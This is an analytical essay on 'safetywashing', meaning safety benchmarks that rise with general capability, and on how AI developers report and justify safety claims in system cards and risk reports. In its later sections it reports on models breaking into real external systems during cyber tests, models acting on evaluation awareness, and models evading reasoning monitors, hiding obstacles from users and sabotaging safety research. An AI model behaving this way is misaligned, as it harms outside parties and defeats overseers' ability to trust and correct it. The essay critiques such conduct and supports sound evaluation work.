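Waymo and Cruise publicised crash rates, which clearly measure safety even though they miss some dangers. AI developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Some are called safety benchmarks because they cover subjects such as truthfulness, ethics or resistance to misuse. A model that knows more and reasons better will often score higher on these too, even if its developer did no safety work.

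### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The post *Safetywashing* proposed the word in 2022, by analogy with greenwashing, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Its AI example is a start-up that was training models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

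*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. For example, a company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or publicise a safety team that has little power. One reader objected that people can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term could become a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagrees. Vaintrob agreed this was a good point.

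Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, a research paper with the same title as the post, to mean presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. This narrower definition partly answers the objection, because researchers can check whether a safety score rises with capability without first agreeing on what safety is. The definition also doesn't require anyone to deceive. Ren and colleagues describe companies that report flattering scores to look responsible, researchers who present ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and work that people count as safety research only because a safety team did it.

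The term's meaning has since widened again. *Safety Washing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies it to any systematic overestimate of a language model's safety by current evaluation methods.

### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

The study covered 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and separately 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text. Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because its scores were more spread out.

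They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This one sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models, because a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others. Each model's value for the sum is its capabilities score.

Finally, they arranged the scores on each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated their rank correlation with the capabilities scores. The correlation is 1 if both sets of scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

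The table below uses invented scores for four models, two capability benchmarks and three safety benchmarks to illustrate the method. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Lack of weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.65 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.45 | 45 | 80 | 70 |
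| C | 70 | 20 | 0.07 | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 2.03 | 75 | 70 | 40 |
| Correlation with capabilities score | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Model A is 1.26 standard deviations below average on knowledge and 1.07 below on maths. Because this example has only two capability benchmarks and they rise together, the method gives each a weight of about 0.71. A's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.26 − 1.07), or −1.65. This weighted sum accounts for 88% of the variation in the example.

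The rank correlation for n models is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

On truthfulness, B and C swap places, so each is one rank away from its capability rank. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. As an example of a high correlation, they cite the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, which correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

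### Which benchmarks rose with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. These are some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
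| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
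| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

WMDP's correlation with capability is negative almost by definition, since the score falls when a model answers more questions correctly. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks, but their correlations with capability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may generally track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but warn against assuming this without measuring it.

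Even the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a test tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

A model's Brier score depends on its accuracy as well as its calibration, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 because the second model is right more often. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A company could therefore use the Brier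 score to show progress on calibration just by releasing a more accurate model.

### What a high correlation allows

If the developer of model B in the invented example replaced it with model D, the company could accurately advertise a rise in truthfulness from 45 to 75. Users would hear fewer falsehoods, but the company would be presenting an ordinary upgrade as a safety advance, and might not mention that the new model also has much more knowledge about weapons.

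Ren and colleagues found an example in BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the correct response is that the text doesn't provide an answer. BBQ also includes questions that the text does answer, as a comparison. Scores on the answerable questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the answerable questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

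That does not show that Google DeepMind meant to mislead anyone. A correlation describes the scores of a group of models, and the staff who chose the metric may have been following common practice.

A high correlation with general capability also does not make a safety property unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose needs a true answer, however the developer achieved it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, concludes that safety researchers should prioritize problems that will not shrink as models improve anyway. This is sensible if the benchmark captures the problem, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not, in which case the score could keep rising while the danger remained.

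A commenter on the post, shash42, questioned what the correlations mean. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also had more time to work on safety, so both could contribute to a higher score. Including more models with special safety training could also artificially lower a correlation. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding which problems will persist in larger models.

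### When safety work raises a correlated score

Suppose the developer of model B trains it specifically for honesty, which raises its truthfulness from 45 to 65 and leaves its capability unchanged. The four models still rank in the same order on truthfulness, so the correlation stays at 0.8. A high correlation among existing models therefore doesn't show that safety work has little effect on a benchmark. Researchers can attribute the gain to the training if they test the same model before and after it.

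Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but doubt they will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular and they face pressure to raise the score by any means. Early research on whether image-recognition systems could handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Researchers in some fields, such as the detection of inputs unlike a system's training data, still control for it. Ren and colleagues still prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as calibration error does.

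Their reply is more convincing about product launches than about research. A company launching a new model has usually changed its size, data and safety training at once, and customers have no earlier version that differs only in its safety training. But the company could compare the model with others of similar capability. In the invented example, B's new score of 65 looks impressive next to C's 40, since C is slightly more capable.

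Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that the correlation ignores how much a score changes. If the weakest model scored 50 and the strongest 52, the correlation could be perfect, but nobody could advertise a two-point rise as a breakthrough. Khoja largely agreed and added that an effective safety method would usually stand out on such a benchmark.

### Results from newer models

The 2024 study's figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models it used, such as Llama-3 and Qwen-1.5, are long out of date. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable results, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators had set out to measure. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For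 privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

Not every safety benchmark tracks general capability. Some test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. A developer that published only its results on the first kind could therefore improve its score by making the model refuse more requests, harmful or not.

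*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are towards unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Models' safety scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Ren and colleagues had studied the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment, meaning how well AI follows its operators' goals. *PropensityBench* treats it as a measure of general capability, much as Ren and colleagues had argued it was.

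*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. A model's average accuracy on the two kinds of record correlated with its MMLU score at 0.71, but the share of safe records it labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. As with calibration, the scoring rule largely determined whether the benchmark tracked capability.

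A simpler weakness of R-Judge's headline metric, F1, is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore real models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. The program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its labels are correct because 52.7% of the test records are unsafe. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

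On AgentHarm, another of the four, a model can score as safe because it lacks skill. The benchmark scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The model with the best safety score, Llama-3.1-8B, had the second-lowest of 18 scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It also labelled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records correctly. But the weakest model on GPQA did poorly on AgentHarm, so lack of skill is at most part of the explanation.

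Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. Early on, with seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to be worse at recognizing safe records (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In the invented example with four models, random scores would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour in use

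Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Its scores can still give users little information about safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with evaluating language models, distinguishes several kinds of validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. These include whether the test covers the relevant subject and whether its scores support claims about later behaviour in use. A test that gives the same score every time can still fail on both.

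Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on the second by comparing safety benchmarks with separate tests of behaviour. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks among 19 models, though the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. The correlation was only 0.13 with tests of whether models would resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios.

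General knowledge was no more reliable a predictor. Among the original models, the more knowledgeable ones were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16. They caution that none of these outside tests estimates how much harm models do in actual use. The blackmail scenarios are fictional, and a model may act differently with a real company's email.

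*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found widespread flaws that weakened the claims based on them. The benchmarks covered capability as well as safety. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point improvement is a real advance or luck.

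Desai and colleagues found that tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often rank models quite differently, which is another reason to be careful with the names of benchmarks. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two tests agreed more closely if they shared a format than if they shared a subject. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade answers agreed especially closely. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A word like "bias" covers many things, and a model may treat men and women alike in loan decisions and still repeat stereotypes in stories.

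### How developers choose what to report

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies that criticised benchmarks. They found that benchmark scores are central to marketing new models and that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks. The recurring problems they list include misaligned incentives and the gaming of results. One would expect much the same problems when companies reward their staff for what outsiders can measure.

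Developers mostly choose their own safety benchmarks, and use only a small fraction of those available. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often report a single measure of bias, accuracy on BBQ. But models' rankings on BBQ resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or may have failed to notice that the text does not give the answer. Better reasoning would correct that oversight and raise the score, even if the model remained just as prejudiced.

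Companies appear to be publicising a property that is easy to demonstrate, though they may also have more innocent reasons for reporting BBQ, such as that it is well known, easy to mark automatically and reported by their competitors. A familiar benchmark also lets readers compare models, which a better but obscure one would not. Choosing a popular test is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to hide anything. However, BBQ produces a bias score from the same answers as its accuracy score, so a company that has already run the test could publish both with very little extra work.

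## What AI developers report in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety scores in system cards, alongside other test results and a conclusion about how dangerous the model is. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so they rely on the company to explain what it measured and how the results led to the conclusion.

### One claim about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk", meaning a very low risk that the model would do serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic repeated this conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5. It described the main test of the model's behaviour in its launch announcement.

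| Step | What Anthropic reported | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | An automated assessment looked for actions such as deceiving people or helping them misuse the model | How the model behaves in scenarios of their own | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised Anthropic's test |
| Result | Misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" | How the published score compares with those of earlier models | How often the model would misbehave in real use |
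| Conclusion | Alignment risk was "very low" | Whether the argument is logical | Evidence about training and monitoring that only Anthropic's staff can see |

The last step is the biggest, since a model can behave well in invented scenarios and still cause a disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the company's reasoning more fully, arguing from eight claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim: the alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the way it trained these particular models. This structure lets readers see how much depends on the claim. If it is wrong, Anthropic thinks its other protections are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

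Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, soon after it began disclosing incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

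Anthropic has since published more about whether its models recognise tests. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it reviewed transcripts from an automated audit using interpretability tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a model. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure this awareness, but objects that it gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

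A simple calculation shows why the direction matters. If s is the share of transcripts in which the model acts on a belief that it is in a test, then

observed rate of misbehaviour = s × (rate when it believes this) + (1 − s) × (rate otherwise)

If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and s is 0.43, then its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't suspect one is the observed rate divided by 0.57. An observed 1% would mean about 1.8%, or about 3.5% if the tools also missed such suspicions in half of the remaining transcripts. But the audit could instead exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be more reckless, as the break-ins suggest.

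### How much outsiders can verify

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable under a six-part rubric. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and a lack of access to what the company had used to run it. A claim that can't be verified may still be true. Chaudhury worked alone and presents the audit as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share of verifiable claims could be from about 13% to 33%.

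*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that covered capability as well as safety, analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, developers had supplied 0.0% of these settings and outsiders 16.6%. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The study drew on databases of results, so some of the missing settings may be in the original documents.

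The closest comparison for the most dangerous subjects uses STREAM, a checklist of what companies should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then the group settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

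Sixteen of the checklist's 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one company, but the reporting on individual tests was incomplete. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another in the same report. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company met the other seven. None printed a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. The checklist did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so the scores make them look worse than they should. But these reports were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry probably did worse.

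A missing detail can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format apparently was not sensitive enough to detect the improvement. OpenAI does not appear to have had a policy of choosing easy tests. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI made another test harder and explained the change clearly.

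Google DeepMind compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes Gemini look better by comparison, but readers could not have known from the original chart that Gemini was near expert level. Google DeepMind did give confidence intervals for its virology result, which the other two companies did not.

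Companies can have good reasons for leaving things out. A detailed question about weaponising a virus might help someone do it, and once a company publishes a test, the answers can end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues therefore accepted omissions made for security reasons if a third party vouched for the missing details. They also suggest publishing one sample question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI has done. But a company can report how many times it ran a test, how well human experts did on it, and what score would have changed its conclusion without giving a terrorist any useful information.

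### What developers say about their motives

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about why companies disclose. The study examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of that subject, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand and interpret the results.

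Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included outside studies because they covered one of these subjects, but included developers' reports because the company had released a model. The decline in developers' own reporting is more informative. Their average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta's bias score fell from 3 for its early Llama models to 1 for Llama 4, though it still scored 3 on the environment. These companies had reported on such things before, so a lack of methods cannot fully explain the decline.

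Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models. One, who worked on model design at an American company, said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another company employee said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". In these accounts, companies choose subjects partly by how the results will affect customers and leave the others alone, which is close to what the first hypothesis predicts.

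Companies' desire to sell their products also led to some thorough testing. Interviewees said that companies worry about damage to their reputation if a model produces offensive or harmful content, and the designer said that such content receives "very intensive evaluation". Developers also reported on this subject most consistently. Other interviewees gave explanations that have little to do with image, such as too few staff and a lack of good methods. One said that companies run evaluations to make informed decisions about risk.

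The sample is small, and only five of the ten participants worked for companies. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals from those contacts. The interviewers showed participants charts of the gaps in reporting before asking them to explain those gaps, which may have encouraged critical answers. Only one person made the comment about product adoption. None of the interviews was about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and a company might downplay its electricity use but still be candid about whether its model can help someone start an epidemic. The interviews show that this motive exists in the industry, but not how common it is or how much it affects the most serious tests.

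Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations and more than 150 documents, found that the leading companies had made significant progress in publishing information about how people use their models, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their policies. The public still does not know how common serious incidents are. Usage data is valuable to policymakers, but it also shows how popular a product is.

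### Whether the results support the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their models' results, which often looked strong, indicated that the models were safe. OpenAI's o3 came close to the maximum score on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not explain why it believed they could not already do so. Another OpenAI model solved 70% of a set of professional-level cybersecurity challenges, and the company did not say what percentage would have worried it.

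Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies underestimated what their models could do. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a low score is reassuring on a test of dangerous abilities, so a badly run test works in the company's favour. A tester might withhold useful tools or allow only one attempt. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One score on AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. Outside researchers raised a Meta model's score on one set of cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman acknowledged choosing striking examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison.

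Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) gives an example of the opposite incentive. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it prompted the model to reason step by step on a knowledge test and compared the result with scores that other models had achieved without this help. GPT-4o scored 88.7% with the prompting and 87.2% under the same conditions as the other models. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompting for GPT-4o but not that the other models had gone without it.

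Chan also criticises OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five stages of the task. OpenAI tested each stage separately, applied a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task and that the combined effect was significant. Corrections for multiple tests are standard, and OpenAI may have been cautious about false alarms, but in a safety study that caution makes it easier to miss a real danger.

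Some of these complaints apply less to the 2026 reports. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two conditions for a "Critical" level of cyber capability. One is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. The company then concluded that Astra had reached this level. The condition is vague about what counts as "many", but it is much clearer than a percentage with no threshold. Anthropic's August report has a limitations section as well as the eight claims, so readers can at least see which step they disagree with.

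Stein-Perlman objected when Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, since a less capable model may still be dangerous. Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2026, when it supported its assessment of Opus 5 partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. This is a better argument because Fable 5 had at least passed its own assessment, but any error in that assessment carries over to Opus 5. Five weeks later, Anthropic rated the risk from its newest model as "low" rather than very low.

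Some tests are also now too easy to show the limits of good models. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access. METR's judgement may well be right, but it depends heavily on what the developer told it. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it for the card, as it could with METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 (2026).

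*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these results depended on internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than the others about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

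Simula's more serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported bad results under a reassuring headline. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model also handled self-harm risks less well and was worse at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers. Anthropic reported these findings in the card, but its launch announcement described misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model. Both statements may be accurate, since an average can hide a particular fault, as Waymo's crash rate did, and a tiny rate may still be tiny after a sevenfold increase. But the increase is probably the more important finding for a company that plans to use the model in safety research.

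The researchers also criticised a safeguard that, without telling the user, reduced Fable 5's performance on requests about building advanced AI. Customers could object to the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it in the *System Card*, writing that it "will not be visible to the user". According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company revised the description on 11 June, two days after publication. A fuller version of the changelog explains that Anthropic had replaced the hidden reduction with a switch to an older model.

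### Unfavourable findings that developers published

System cards often include findings that make a product look worse, which companies would have little reason to publish if they used the cards only to win acceptance. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's alignment risk was very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's "monitorability", meaning how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. It also acknowledged that its tests are less informative when a model can recognise them.

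OpenAI's next system card reported further problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), added that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which is useful information for customers who delegate work to them.

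These disclosures differ in how much they reveal about a company's motives. Anthropic's break-ins affected other people's systems, so the victims might have discovered them anyway, which gives a company a selfish reason to disclose first. Cruise did not do so and suffered serious consequences. But few outsiders could have discovered that Astra had become harder to monitor, or what Anthropic's tools had shown about Mythos 5.2 during an audit. Disclosing findings like these is better evidence that at least some of the people who write system cards are trying to inform readers.

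A company's wish to be trusted could still explain such disclosures, since admitting to small faults may make it more believable when it says that the overall risk is low. This would fit the second hypothesis, that the wish for acceptance leads to fuller disclosure, but it would not guarantee that the company's conclusions were right. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about one of the risks from autonomous models, even though the system card reported plenty of awkward facts.

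OpenAI also used its response to a failure to promote a new model. In July 2026, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The company had learned from the accident and measured the right kind of behaviour, which is much better than citing an unrelated average. But 100 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

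### Whether danger is good advertising

Some critics suspect that companies publicise alarming findings because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. The suspicion is easiest to understand in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A firm that wants to test its defences could read that as a description of a useful product, and an investor could read it as a sign that OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

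This theory works less well for findings about how models behave. Hardly anyone wants to buy an agent that evades its monitors, fails to mention a missing file or undermines the research it is supposed to be doing. Such findings might suggest that a model is cunning, but a company has many easier ways to show that its model is clever. If advertising were the main motive, system cards would probably include many findings about frightening abilities and very few about embarrassing behavior, but the 2026 cards include both.

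The 2025 reports are also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies want their models to sound dangerous. A company with that aim would have given its model every tool and as many attempts as possible, then announced that it had crossed the threshold. Stein-Perlman complained that companies tested too weakly and concluded that most of their models were below it. Crossing a threshold can oblige a company to add costly safeguards, which gives it a reason to play the danger down. A company can have both incentives, boasting about general ability while describing the specific danger as manageable.

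A model that is seen as dangerous can also create problems for its developer. OpenAI added monitoring for misalignment wherever its outside customers use Astra with tools, which it said takes a significant amount of computing power. According to Simula, an emergency US export-control order citing national security barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply. Nothing in Simula's account suggests that the system card prompted the order, but developers would have a commercial reason to avoid risking one.

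A finding can also be good advertising and still be true. If a model discovers a serious flaw in a web browser, the browser's makers can confirm the flaw, whatever the developer gains from the publicity. Anyone outside OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm that Astra never exceeds its instructions, which is the claim that would reassure most of its customers.

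## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

System cards often base their conclusions on evidence that only the developer's staff can see. A developer can partly solve this by showing the evidence to an outside evaluator, who publishes an opinion. METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but found serious weaknesses in the arguments. Twice, it saw private material that was less reassuring than what Anthropic had told the public.

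### METR and the first risk report

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations, but accepts none made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It takes no fees from the companies, though they give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of a model. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need the company's cooperation to write these reviews.

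A risk report is a developer's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and it covers a period rather than a single release. Anthropic published its first in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later impose on itself under its safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 or a similar model might act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

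Anthropic's case covered nine routes to disaster, such as a model sabotaging safety research or distorting decisions inside a major government. The company made three general claims against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

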